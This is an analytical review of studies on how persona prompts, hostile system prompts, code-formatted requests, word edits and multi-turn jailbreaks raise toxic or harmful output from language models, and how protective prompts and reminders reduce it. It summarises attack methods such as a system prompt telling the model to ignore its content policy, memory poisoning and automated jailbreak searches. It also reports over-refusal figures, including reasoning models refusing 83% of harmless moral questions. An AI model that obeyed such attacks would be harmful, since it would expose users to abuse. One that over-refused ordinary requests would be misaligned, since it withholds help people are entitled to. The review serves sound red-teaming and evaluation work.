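None of these averages is a toxic rate, because an average of 0.42 could mean that nearly all replies were mildly rude or that fewer than half were extremely abusive. Deshpande and colleagues do report that more than 8% of responses to neutral requests scored above 0.5, but this figure appears to pool all the personas.

Personas of historical figures had less effect than the bare negative descriptions, and the effect depended on the task. Dictator personas scored 0.40 when the model gave opinions but 0.16 when it completed sentences. Scores also varied widely within a category, ranging among male politicians from 0.13 for Nelson Mandela to 0.35 for Richard Nixon. The researchers asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "good" or "bad", and its answers correlated with the toxicity scores at 0.7. The tested model apparently reproduced each figure's reputation,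 so these scores are not evidence of how the people themselves spoke.

### The same test on Chinese models

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, adapted the persona test to four newer models: Qwen-Turbo, Ernie-4.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. They translated the personas into Chinese, removed some that they considered unsuitable, and asked the models about 240 social groups. They collected three replies for each combination, about 1.48 million in total.

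For each request, the researchers divided the toxicity score with a persona by the score without one:

$$r=\frac{\text{toxicity with the persona}}{\text{toxicity without it}}$$

They then took the median ratio for each persona and type of request. When the request called for toxic remarks, "a hateful person" multiplied Qwen's score by about 9.4. "A nasty person" multiplied DeepSeek's by more than 10, even with milder requests. Hunyuan's ratios mostly stayed between 1 and 1.3. Ernie had the largest ratio, more than 40, when the researchers asked "a dreadful person" to say something good.

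That last ratio makes the change sound worse than it is. A Perspective score cannot exceed 1, so a ratio above 40 requires a score below 0.025 without the persona. A rise from 0.005 to 0.2, for example, would be fortyfold but leave the reply well below the usual 0.5 threshold. Liu and colleagues also note that Ernie's starting score was near zero, although they regard the change as significant. A difference in toxic rates would be easier to interpret than a ratio of scores.

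Hunyuan's low ratios may also partly reflect its refusals. It refused close to half of the prompts at the first attempt, while DeepSeek refused about 7%. The toxicity scores exclude refusals, so if Hunyuan refused the requests most likely to draw abuse, its remaining answers would look mild. Its users would still see less abuse, but the low ratio would not mean that the personas had no effect on the model.

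Liu and colleagues also report that refusals became less common when they repeated a request. Over ten attempts, Qwen's refusal rate fell from about 30% to below 20%. The attempts shared no conversation, so earlier ones could not have influenced later ones. In the main analysis, a prompt counted as refused only if the model refused every time. Under that rule, adding attempts can lower the refusal rate but not raise it, which probably explains the decline. Someone who can set a persona and retry would still benefit.

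### Direct instructions to be toxic

A system prompt can also include an explicit request for toxic language. Wang and colleagues compared a neutral system prompt with a hostile one on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The neutral prompt described the model as a helpful assistant. The hostile prompt added that the model could ignore its maker's content policy and that rude, disrespectful language was preferable.

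The models continued 1,200 toxic and 1,200 non-toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Each opening got 25 replies, and the table gives the share of openings with at least one toxic reply.

| System prompt | Sentence openings | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Non-toxic | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Neutral | Toxic | 32% | 31% |
| Hostile | Non-toxic | 99% | 100% |
| Hostile | Toxic | 98% | 100% |

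Whether the opening was toxic strongly affected the toxic rate under a neutral system prompt but hardly affected it under a hostile one. GPT-3, a raw text predictor, produced a toxic reply to 31% of the non-toxic openings in the same test. The newer models were much safer than GPT-3 by default but much worse under hostile instructions.

These figures are the share of openings that drew at least one toxic reply in 25 tries. A 17% chance of a toxic reply would be enough to produce the 99% figure if all openings carried equal risk and replies were independent, though the true toxic rate of replies could be far higher. On non-toxic openings, the highest scores averaged 0.76 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, so the worst replies were usually well above the threshold, but these averages do not show how typical such replies were.

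The comparison does not isolate the system prompt either, because in the hostile condition Wang and colleagues repeated the hostile instructions in the user's message. A deployer can do this by adding text to every message, so the test represents a hostile deployer well, but it may overstate the effect of changing the system prompt alone.

To find harder openings, the researchers also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue the toxic openings. They then split each result in half and kept the 1,200 most toxic second halves from each model as new openings. With the neutral system prompt, the share of openings that drew toxic replies fell from 32% to between 7% and 13% for GPT-3.5 and from 31% to between 17% and 19% for GPT-4, perhaps because blatant abuse in the request prompted more refusals. With the hostile system prompt, the share was at least 96% in every case. A tester who ranked openings by how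 much toxicity they drew would therefore find clear differences under the neutral system prompt but almost none under the hostile one.

In a further test, Wang and colleagues wrote system prompts of four types, 33 in all: direct instructions, assigned roles, games, and requests for a reply in the form of a computer program. The models gave one reply to each toxic opening at a temperature of zero, so repeated attempts could not raise the toxic rate.

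Direct instructions were the most effective type of prompt on average. Roles worked less well, possibly because those prompts were longer and more complicated, which made them harder for the models to follow. But the most effective single prompt combined a role with direct instructions. GPT-4 was more toxic than GPT-3.5 on average, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4 following instructions more accurately.

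The three most effective prompts all told the model to swear. This is a demanding test of whether a model will break a rule about language, but it makes the results harder to interpret because toxicity classifiers tend to give swearing a high score. A reply can count as toxic without insulting or threatening anyone, and a prompt that produces a lot of profanity can outrank one that produces politely worded hatred.

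### Hostile and protective prompts on reasoning models

The newest of these comparisons also includes protective prompts. Kini and colleagues gave 15 open models the same 1,200 toxic openings under three neutral, six hostile and five protective system prompts. The hostile prompts included instructions to swear, assigned characters and word games. The protective prompts prohibited toxic or offensive content, some even if the user asked for it.

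The task message stayed the same under all three kinds of system prompt, so this comparison isolates the effect of the system prompt better than the 2023 test did. In Kini and colleagues' example, the message reminds the model of its system instructions, which may have strengthened the effect of both the hostile and the protective prompts.

Five of the models were ordinary instruction-following models, and the rest were reasoning models, trained to work through problems in steps. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate worked examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers or other signs of good reasoning, and distillation trains it on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The table gives average Perspective scores as percentages. The hostile column averages the paper's scores for individual models.

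| Models | Neutral prompt | Hostile prompt | Protective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following originals | 17.72 | 34.20 | 13.46 |
| After supervised reasoning training | 41.93 | 49.19 | 40.89 |
| After reinforcement learning | 31.37 | 44.94 | 20.89 |
| After distillation | 20.28 | 45.14 | 13.77 |

Kini and colleagues also report the toxic rate, the share of replies that scored 0.5 or more. They call it toxicity probability, a name that Wang and colleagues use for a different measure, a best-of-25 rate. Averaged over the five originals, the toxic rate was about 13% with neutral system prompts. Hostile prompts nearly tripled it, to about 36%, and protective prompts cut it by about two fifths, to about 8%.

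The averages hide large differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B had an average score of 8.1 with both neutral and hostile prompts, so the hostile instructions had no visible effect. Qwen2.5 14B's average score rose from 27.4 with neutral prompts to 57.7 with hostile ones. Protective prompts lowered the toxic rate from 7% to 1% for Qwen3 4B, but only from 28% to 21% for Qwen2.5 7B. The average effect of a system prompt on the toxic rate therefore depends on which models are included.

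This matters when judging reasoning training, because the average for the originals covers all five models, while each type of reasoning training has counterparts for only some of them. The next table compares each group only with the originals that Kini and colleagues paired it with.

| Reasoning training | Hostile prompt: original | Hostile prompt: reasoning model | Protective prompt: original | Protective prompt: reasoning model |
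|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 47.5 | 49.2 | 18.7 | 40.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 44.9 | 6.8 | 20.9 |
| Distillation | 37.7 | 45.1 | 15.6 | 13.8 |

With protective prompts, the supervised models scored about twice as high as their originals, compared with about three times as high in the overall averages. The models trained with reinforcement learning look worse with these prompts than in the overall averages, scoring about three times as high as their originals instead of about one and a half times. Distilled models were slightly less toxic than their originals under protective prompts and more toxic under hostile ones.

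Supervised training seems to have made the models less responsive to system prompts in either direction. The gap between hostile and protective prompts was almost 29 points for the three original models and about 8 after the training. The trained models also refused 83% of harmless moral questions, up from 0.5% for the originals, which suggests that the training disrupted more than the suppression of toxic language. Another, simpler cause may be that some answers repeated the toxic opening. The researchers scored only the final answers, not the reasoning, but such an answer would still score highly under any system prompt. They do not report how often this happened.

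The increase in the reinforcement learning group also cannot come entirely from reinforcement learning. The paired models share a family or a size, but developers did not always train the new model from the original in its pair. DeepScaleR's developers, for example, started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. With protective prompts, the original Qwen model scores 10.5, the distilled model 18.0 and DeepScaleR 18.5, so most of the increase at that size was present before reinforcement learning began.

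Kini and colleagues suggest that reasoning training raises toxicity by moving a model's behaviour away from that of the original. They measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a reply from the reasoning model, and *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of that reply under the reasoning model and the original model. The measure is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the reasoning model produces more replies that the original would rarely produce.

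For the models with 1.5 billion parameters under neutral prompts, drift was 474 after supervised training, 357 after distillation and 346 after reinforcement learning. Their average toxicity scores were 40.4, 23.3 and 23.6, respectively. The most toxic model had drifted furthest, but three models are too few to establish a pattern, and two of them are closely related. Longer replies also increase total drift, since each word adds to it. Kini and colleagues describe drift as a warning sign rather than a proven cause.

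### Do protective instructions hold up under attack?

The fall from 13% to 8% among the original models is good evidence that protective prompts can reduce toxic output on a fixed list of openings. However, such a prompt gave no protection against the human attackers in Ganguli and colleagues' study.

A safety reminder is a related defence in which the deployer adds protective text to each user message, in addition to the system prompt. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes *Self-Reminder*, a widely tested version that puts one instruction to behave responsibly before the message and another after it, so the attacker's text does not come last.

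Mia and colleagues tested this reminder on Llama 3.1 8B with nine kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate fell from 34.0% to 6.4%. Most of the attacks that had worked before worked much less often:

| Attack | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, which searches for effective prompts automatically | 76% | 20% |
| CodeChameleon, which presents the request as a coding task | 62% | 18% |
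| DeepInception, which nests the request in fiction | 42% | 8% |
| TAP, which tries and prunes many rewordings | 40% | 6% |
| Cipher, which encodes the request | 40% | 0% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 requests per attack, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. The overall reduction is too large to be chance. The requests came from AdvBench, a general collection of harmful requests, so the result concerns compliance with harmful requests rather than toxic output.

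The reminder also made Llama refuse more safe questions. Its refusal rate on them rose from 8% to 22% on XSTest, which includes safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. Qwen3.5 4B's rate rose less, from 2.4% to 4.8%, and the judge rated its answers to safe questions as more useful with the reminder than without it. A deployer would need to measure both effects on its own model.

Results were less consistent when Llama worked as part of an agent, a system that plans tasks, stores information and uses tools. AgenticRed, an attack that evolves its methods over many attempts, succeeded on 25.0% of tasks without the reminder and 19.2% with it. TRACE, which splits a harmful goal into steps, succeeded on 11.5% either way. The reminder helped more against MINJA, which plants harmful material in the agent's memory and succeeded on 17.3% of tasks without the reminder and 5.8% with it. These percentages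 fit a set of 52 tasks, so with the reminder AgenticRed succeeded on three fewer tasks and MINJA on six fewer.

An agent could also give a safe final answer after doing unsafe work. With the reminder, 89% of the agent's planning under TRACE was still unsafe, compared with 91% without it. Filtering the final answer may be enough to protect the reader when a chatbot only shows text, but an agent that can post messages might send an abusive one before the final answer appears.

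*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* argues that instructions and reminders are a weak defence because they leave the model's internal tendency towards toxic text unchanged. It cites earlier research for this claim but does not test a protective prompt. Its experiments test a way of changing the model's internal calculations.

Before choosing each word or piece of a word, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. The researchers collected toxic continuations and calculated which small changes to *h* would most affect the probability of the toxic words. They extracted the 1,024 most important directions of change and built a projection *P* that picks out the part of *h* lying along them. While the model writes, the method removes a fraction *β* of that part:

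$$h'=h-\beta Ph$$

With *β* set to 0.5, the average toxicity score of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, fell from 50.4% to 31.4%. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 7.7 to 9.2. On GPT-2 Medium, from 2019, the method had almost no effect on toxicity, which the paper attributes to the model's limited capacity. Another possible explanation is that GPT-2 Medium's *h* has only 1,024 numbers, so 1,024 independent directions cover all of it. The method then shrinks the whole of *h* instead of removing a toxic part.

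This kind of intervention does not rely on the model following an instruction, so an attacker cannot remove it with a prompt. Anyone running a downloadable model could still switch it off. The experiments used sentence openings instead of adaptive attacks and did not test a protective prompt for comparison, so they do not show which defence would work better against a hostile user.

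## How do the wording and format of a single request change the toxic rate?

Most chatbot users cannot edit the system prompt, but they can change their own message by choosing milder words, asking for a story, switching languages or writing the request as computer code. Researchers have measured the effect of each change, but only on models from spring 2025 or earlier, so the comparisons are more informative than the rates themselves.

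### Must the prompt itself be toxic?

A harmless-looking message can draw an abusive reply. In *Why So Toxic?* (2022), Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues sent a million comments from 4chan's politics board and a million from Reddit to two small chatbots, BlenderBot-small and TwitterBot. Perspective API scored the comments and the replies, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. About 8% of BlenderBot-small's replies to the 4chan comments were toxic. Toxic replies to non-toxic comments made up 5.2% of all exchanges, and toxic replies to toxic comments made up 3.2%.

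Non-toxic comments drew more toxic replies in total only because there were more of them. BlenderBot-small gave a toxic reply to about 7% of the non-toxic comments and 11% of the toxic ones, and TwitterBot to about 4% and 15%.

Si and colleagues then built an attacker, ToxicBuddy, by training GPT-2 on the non-toxic comments that had drawn toxic replies. They used it to write 3,000 new messages and sent these to three chatbots that were not used in the training. The table shows the share of exchanges in which a non-toxic message drew a toxic reply.

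| Chatbot | Ordinary safe messages | ToxicBuddy messages |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-medium | 0.71% | 3.27% |
| BlenderBot-large | 0.71% | 6.67% |
| DialoGPT | 0.00% | 8.27% |

On TwitterBot, which had supplied the training examples, the share was 23.5%.

ToxicBuddy also appears to draw toxic replies more often than openly offensive messages do. Offensive messages scored 1% or less on this measure, but the comparison is unfair because the measure leaves out toxic replies to toxic messages. A second classifier, applied only to the replies, supports the same conclusion. It flagged 5.8% of BlenderBot-large's replies to ToxicBuddy, 1.0% of its replies to offensive messages, and 3.1% of its replies to messages that people had written to trick a chatbot.

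"Non-toxic" here means only that a message scored below 0.5. Many of the messages that worked were questions about religion, ethnicity or politics, which often lead to abuse on 4chan. Others were bland, such as one asking what a conversation had been about.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of toxic prompts. They gave seven open models the toxic and non-toxic sentence openings that Wang and colleagues had assembled, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the "toxicity probability" was 2.6% after non-toxic openings and 62.8% after toxic ones. For Mistral 7B Instruct, it rose from 4.7% to 79.3%. For the versions of these two models without instruction training, it rose from 20–22% to about 99%.

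These figures are almost certainly percentages of prompts, because the set of non-toxic openings has 1,200 prompts and each of its seven figures matches a whole number of them. For example, 2.58% is 31 prompts.

So a model can produce toxic text without a toxic prompt, but a toxic prompt can raise the rate a great deal. It is less clear how much toxic wording raises it in requests, because these prompts were unfinished sentences. An abusive sentence is most likely to continue with more abuse, and the toxic replies sampled and read for the study often repeated the kind of toxicity in the prompt.

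### Which words raise the rate?

Averages over whole sets of prompts cannot show which part of a prompt matters. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* tests this by hiding words one at a time. Its algorithm first samples 100 replies to a prompt and counts the toxic ones. If there are more than five, it replaces each word in turn with a blank and samples 100 new replies. The effect of word *i* is the difference

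$$\Delta_i = p(x) - p(x_{-i})$$

where *p*(*x*) is the toxic rate of replies to the full prompt and *p*(*x*<sub>−*i*</sub>) is the rate with the word hidden. A word counts as an explanation if hiding it brings the rate below 5%. If no single word is enough, the algorithm tries small groups.

Llama 3.1 8B produced toxic continuations in 9 of 100 tries when given a half-sentence about the news site Breitbart and the Confederate flag. Hiding either the word "Under" or the name "Bannon" reduced the count to zero, and hiding "published" reduced it to two. None of these words is offensive, so a filter for offensive words would have missed them.

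Chance can affect such results because there are so few toxic replies. The same half-sentence drew 6 toxic replies from OLMo 2 1B, a very small model. If the true rate was 6% and hiding a word had no effect, a new batch of 100 would still contain fewer than five toxic replies about 28% of the time. A fall to zero is much less likely to be chance, but the algorithm tests every word and lists the largest falls first, which favours falls enlarged by chance. The blank itself may also have an effect. If hiding almost any word makes the toxicity disappear, the cause may be the gap rather than the missing word.

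In the paper's partial check, GPT-4o mini wrote new prompts around five randomly chosen words, and OLMo continued them. The toxic rate was 3.0% when the words came from the explanations and 2.3% when they came from anywhere in the most toxic prompts, compared with 0.6% for the original prompts. But results varied widely from prompt to prompt. If each of the new figures averages 100 prompts, the gap between 2.3% and 3.0% could easily be due to chance, and the rise from 0.6% is also uncertain.

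Zhang and colleagues instead estimated each word's influence from the model's internal calculations and found that nouns were the largest group of influential words. This evidence is weaker because nouns are common in any text and the analysis covered only prompts that had led to highly toxic replies.

### Multiples and percentage points

OLMo's rise from 0.6% to 3.0% is a fivefold increase, but it is also an increase of only 2.4 percentage points. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the baseline rate and *p*<sub>1</sub> the new rate, the two ways of describing the change are

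$$\text{multiple}=\frac{p_1}{p_0}\qquad\qquad \text{absolute change}=p_1-p_0$$

OLMo's increase amounts to 24 more toxic replies per 1,000. A model whose toxic rate rises from 77% to nearly 100% produces about 230 more per 1,000, though that is an increase of only 1.3 times.

A very low baseline leaves room for a huge multiple, as with Ernie's fortyfold ratio in the persona tests. Because a toxic rate can't exceed 100%, a model with a 77% baseline can't even double its rate, while one with a 1% baseline could see a hundredfold rise. Ranking models or strategies by their multiples therefore tends to put the models with the lowest baselines at the top, whether or not they end up producing the most abuse.

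### Requests rewritten as code

*Probing AI Safety with Source Code* (Narayan, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports a toxic rate many times higher when a request is written as code than when it is written in plain English. The study gave seven models 2,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, 200 from each tenth of the toxicity scale, and asked them to make each one more toxic. The baseline was a plain English instruction. The code version wrote the same instruction as a function call with the opening as its input.

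Each prompt got five replies, and the researchers kept the one with the highest Perspective score. They also ran the code version for fifteen rounds, feeding the most toxic reply back in each time. The table gives the share of prompts with a reply that scored above 0.5.

| Model | Plain request | Code, one round | Change in points | Code, fifteen rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0% | 62.3% | +62.3 | 87.2% |
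| WizardLM 2 | 46.2% | 91.8% | +45.6 | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.7% | 99.7% | +23.0 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.8% | 94.3% | +16.5 | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.4% | 99.5% | +15.1 | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.4% | 43.0% | +4.6 | 44.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.9% | 9.4% | −3.5 | 84.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo's toxic rate rose from 0% to 62% in one round. This very large change is a clearer measure than the paper's headline figure, which is that the model became 16.5 times more toxic. That figure is the ratio of the average score in the fifteenth round, 0.66, to the baseline average of 0.04. After one round, the average was 0.53, or about 13 times the baseline. The ratio is also imprecise because the baseline is so small that rounding alone could put the true value anywhere from about 15 to 19.

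One round of code raised the toxic rate by about 23 points on average across the seven models, but slightly lowered it for Llama 3 8B, so GPT-4 Turbo's result was not typical. Llama's jump to 84% came from repetition and is not evidence about the format of a single request.

About half of the input sentences were already toxic, because they were spread evenly over the toxicity scale. A program that copied its input would therefore have a toxic rate of about 50%, higher than Mixtral's in any column. But copying cannot explain the whole result, because even when the input's toxicity score was below 0.2, the code version drew replies that averaged around 0.7 across models.

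Code did not always make the replies more toxic on average. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it raised the share of toxic results from 78% to 94% but lowered the average score from 0.76 to 0.65. The researchers tried five function names with this model, and after one round, four of them produced a lower average than the matching plain instruction. Their conclusion that the name hardly matters holds mainly after fifteen rounds, when all five averages were about 0.9 or higher.

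### Tasks that call for offensive words

Changing the task can raise toxicity if the new task is one that a polite answer would not satisfy. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, scored replies from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 52,002 varied instructions. Creative writing had the highest average Perspective score, 0.036, compared with 0.023 for requests for information and 0.018 for coding questions.

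The researchers describe creative writing as up to twice as likely to draw toxic replies, but the averages they compare are all close to zero. Only 13 of the 52,002 replies scored above 0.5, a toxic rate of 0.025%. Some of the prompts behind these 13 replies asked for abuse, such as an insult or an aggressive conversation. Others, such as a request for a substitute for "stupid", only called for a rude word in the answer.

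The researchers turned the first type into a template and wrote 20 undisguised requests for insults in various literary styles. GPT-4 answered all of them, with an average score of 0.478 over five runs. Ten randomly chosen instructions, tested in a separate part of the study, averaged 0.104. The absolute difference of 0.374 is much larger than the one between creative writing and factual questions.

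The older GPT-3.5 averaged 0.334 on the same insult requests. The researchers attribute the gap between it and GPT-4 mainly to refusals, since GPT-3.5 answered only 86% of the time. But if refusals score about zero, its answers averaged about 0.39, still well below GPT-4's. Refusals would then explain less than half of the gap, and milder insults would explain the rest.

When the researchers asked for about 500 words, GPT-4's average Perspective API score fell from 0.478 to 0.382. To check whether Perspective API gives long texts lower scores, they repeated each short insult 25 times, and the scores rose slightly. The drop more likely occurred because the longer replies surrounded the insult with milder text.

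*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Erol, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks on five open vision-language models, which accept images as well as text and had 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The images were hateful or political memes, and the test statistics imply about 2,000 replies for each combination of model and task. Perspective API again scored the replies for toxicity, with a threshold of 0.5.

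| Task | Toxic rate of replies, five-model average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence opening from RealToxicityPrompts | 16.2% | 8.7–21.5% |
| Explain why a meme is funny (dark humour) | 9.2% | 6.6–11.1% |
| Comment on a meme as a character without rules | 4.6% | 0.1–8.8% |
| Respond to a meme as an extremist | 2.1% | 0.5–4.5% |

Target personas were less effective at eliciting toxic replies here than in the tests on ChatGPT, and the two tasks that never asked for aggression produced the most toxic replies. The study has no baseline, such as a neutral request to describe the meme, so its results can be used to rank the four tasks but not to measure how much any of them raised the toxic rate. The ranking also reflects differences in the material, because only the completion task added text from RealToxicityPrompts.

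Which task produces more toxic output depends on the type of abuse. Completion drew far more insults than explaining a dark-humour meme, but explaining the meme drew more identity attacks in four of the five models. This would be expected if the explanations repeated what the memes said about ethnic or religious groups. Perspective API may score such a reply as toxic even when the model is only explaining the joke.

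### Small edits that carry over between models

An attacker can also keep the task and change only a word or two. In *ToxSearch*, Shelar and Desell started from 100 harmful questions and used one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to edit them while another copy answered. The edits included synonyms, opposites, negation, deliberate spelling mistakes and translation into Hindi and back. Perspective API scored one reply to each new prompt, and the search kept the most successful prompts over 50 rounds. The researchers ran the search ten times.

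Every type of edit made replies less toxic on average, by between 0.06 and 0.18 points on the 0–1 scale. The search made progress only because it discarded the edits that failed. Small edits were the most dependable. Swapping a word for its opposite put 6.3% of new prompts into the top tier, compared with 3.0% for paraphrasing the whole question. But a small edit can completely change the request, as when negation turned a question about avoiding manipulation in a business deal into one about how to manipulate somebody.

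To see whether the results carried over, Shelar and Desell tried each of the 437 best prompts once on each of six other open models. The average toxicity score was 0.342 on the original model, 0.240 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and between 0.158 and 0.208 on the other five. Few of these replies would count as toxic at the usual threshold, since the highest score on any of the six models was 0.543.

The drop in toxicity scores from the original model to the others is probably smaller than it looks. The search selected each prompt based on a single reply, so some of the 437 were ordinary prompts that happened to get an unusually toxic reply. A new reply from the original model would probably have scored lower too. The paper also gives no scores for the original questions, so it is unclear whether the evolved prompts were any more effective than those questions on the other models.

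### The language of the prompt

The 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues translated its 20 insult requests into 17 other languages. GPT-4's replies had average toxicity scores of 0.406 in English, 0.526 in Portuguese and 0.602 in German, and the researchers advised users to be more careful in those last two languages. When they translated the replies into English and scored them again, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.387 for English, 0.382 for Portuguese and 0.395 for German. Translation may have softened the insults, or Perspective API may score German and Portuguese more harshly, so these results are poor evidence that GPT-4 was ruder in German.

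Comparing two formats within the same language largely avoids this problem. Narayan and colleagues repeated their code test in Hindi and Indonesian with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 2,000 translated sentences. One round of code raised the share of prompts with a toxic reply from 34% to 59% in Hindi and from 27% to 77% in Indonesian. In English, the share rose from 78% to 94%. Code had a larger effect in Hindi and Indonesian partly because the English baseline left little room for an increase.

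### Missed intent, harmless framing or the task itself

A change of wording might raise the toxic rate because the model fails to detect the hostile intent, because it treats the abuse as fiction or as data to process, or because any good answer to the task contains offensive words. As in the persona tests, the toxic rate depends on both how often the model answers and how toxic its answers are. If the model fails to detect the intent or accepts a harmless framing, it should refuse less often. If the task itself calls for abuse, the answers will tend to be toxic even when the model detects the intent.

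Writing the request as code raised GPT-4 Turbo's score mainly by getting the model to comply. Its average score of 0.04 on a direct request for toxic text suggests that it almost always refused. Narayan and colleagues argue that safety training covers only familiar kinds of input. But the function's name openly stated its purpose, so the model must have interpreted the instruction to carry it out. It may instead have treated the sentence as data in a programming exercise. A plain English request that presented the sentence as data would help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include one.

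Failure to recognize harmful intent can explain little for DeepSeek R1, because the model already produced toxic text for 84% of the plain requests. Writing a request as code also does not always hide its intent. In one example from the 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, a user split a hateful request into pieces of a program. GPT-4 put the pieces together, then refused to continue because the result was hate speech.

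The insult requests are the clearest case of a task that calls for offensive words. GPT-4 answered every one, but refused when the researchers added an ethnic, sexual or other identity group as the target. It could evidently distinguish the two kinds of request, and its training allowed the general insults. Asking for fiction seems to have had little effect on GPT-4 by itself. The study's 18,213 creative-writing prompts averaged only 0.036, and the most toxic replies in the category came from prompts that asked for hostility.

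## Do longer conversations elicit more toxic replies?

A hostile user can open with a harmless message, see how the model responds and adjust over several turns. Attack success rates are usually higher when testers allow this, but part of the increase comes from each extra turn giving the attacker another chance. Most of the measurements cover harmful requests of every kind, and very few isolate abusive language.

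### How a multi-turn attack runs

The tester gives the attacker a goal, usually a base request that the target model would refuse. At turn *t*, the attacker sends a message *q<sub>t</sub>*, and the target model replies with the whole conversation so far in view:

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),\qquad H_{t-1}=(q_1,r_1,\dots,q_{t-1},r_{t-1})$$

The attacker reads each reply and writes the next message. If the goal is an insulting message about a coworker, the attacker might ask for a scene about an office quarrel and then ask for slightly ruder characters in each later message. The conversation typically ends when a judge counts a reply as successful or the turns run out.

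Many attacks are less linear than this. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published attacks from interchangeable parts. After each reply, these attacks can move on, reword the last message and retry, return to an earlier point, or stop. The finished transcript can therefore omit much of what the attack tried. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that one well-known attack, Chain of Attack, deletes turns as it goes, so the target model answers far more messages than the final transcript contains.

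Some attackers write all their messages in advance and send them regardless of how the target model responds. This takes fewer resources and is easy to repeat on other models, but the attacker cannot recover from an unexpected refusal or detect that it has already succeeded.

### Which choices mattered in IBM's study

In *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming* (2025), Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM tested whether ordinary chat models could act as attackers without special training. They picked 100 varied questions from a collection of harmful ones and allowed five turns or attempts for each. The models were Llama 2 13B and 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all from 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo also rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the team kept the highest score for each question.

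The table averages the results over the four models, each attacking a copy of itself.

| Tactic | What the target model receives | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The harmful question, once | 1.07 |
| Insisting | The question, then a fixed request for a different answer | 1.23 |
| Open conversation | The question, then follow-ups from the attacker | 1.52 |
| Concealed conversation | An opening of the attacker's choice, then follow-ups | 1.74 |
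| Separate attempts | Five unconnected messages, starting with the question | 1.84 |
| Concealed conversation with lookahead | The same, with five candidate messages tried at every turn | 2.07 |

Hiding the attacker's goal at the start made attacks more effective against every model except Llama 2 13B. In these concealed conversations, Mixtral was the most effective attacker against all four targets, so using the same model as attacker and target gave no special advantage. When Mixtral attacked itself, turns after the third or fourth added little.

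Lookahead produced the highest average score, but it also drew up to 25 replies per question instead of five. The same judge chose the most harmful candidate at each turn and gave the final score, so some of the lead comes from picking replies that this judge happened to rate highly.

The open conversation and the separate attempts make a much fairer comparison. Both start with the harmful question, allow five replies, and let the attacker read all of the target model's replies. The difference is that the target model can see the earlier exchanges only in the conversation. The conversation scored lower against all four models, so the shared history seems to have hurt the attacker. A target model that has already refused a request may keep refusing. Concealing the goal avoids that problem, and the concealed conversation beat separate attempts against Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, but not against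 the other two.

These scores are averages on a harm scale, not toxic rates, and the questions ranged well beyond abuse.

### Evidence that conversation raises success

The best-known evidence comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 study by Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI. Experienced human attackers tried to break four specially defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Each person had up to 30 minutes to get the model to fulfil one of 240 HarmBench requests. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started afresh, and if a reviewer rejected an apparent success, another person tried. GPT-4o then checked the successes that reviewers had approved.

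The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences.

| Defence | Human attackers, several turns | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

On the fourth defence, the commercial system Cygnet, people succeeded 70.4% of the time.

These enormous gaps are good evidence that a model with a low score against these automated attacks isn't necessarily safe from people. They are weaker evidence about the effect of conversation itself. The human attackers had several turns, but they also had experience and half an hour to work, and sometimes a colleague made another attempt. The study had no group of people limited to one message, so its results can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of human skill. Li and colleagues urge caution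 in comparing the human and automated rates.

Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), in *AutoAdv*, used an automated attacker, Grok-3-mini, which rewrote harmful requests from AdvBench using a few successful human-written jailbreaks as examples. If the target model refused, the attacker used the refusal to write another attempt in the same conversation, until it succeeded or reached a fixed number of turns. The highest success rate was 86%, on Llama 3.1 8B, and the reported gain over a single turn was "up to 51%". If this means 51 percentage points on the same model, a single message worked about 35% of the time.

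Repetition alone could produce a rise of that size. If each message independently had a 35% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.65<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.88). Five real messages would probably do somewhat worse because requests differ in difficulty. Conversation may have made up the difference, but this can't be determined from the study's headline figures. AutoAdv also stored successful patterns for reuse, so the attacker was improving from one request to the next.

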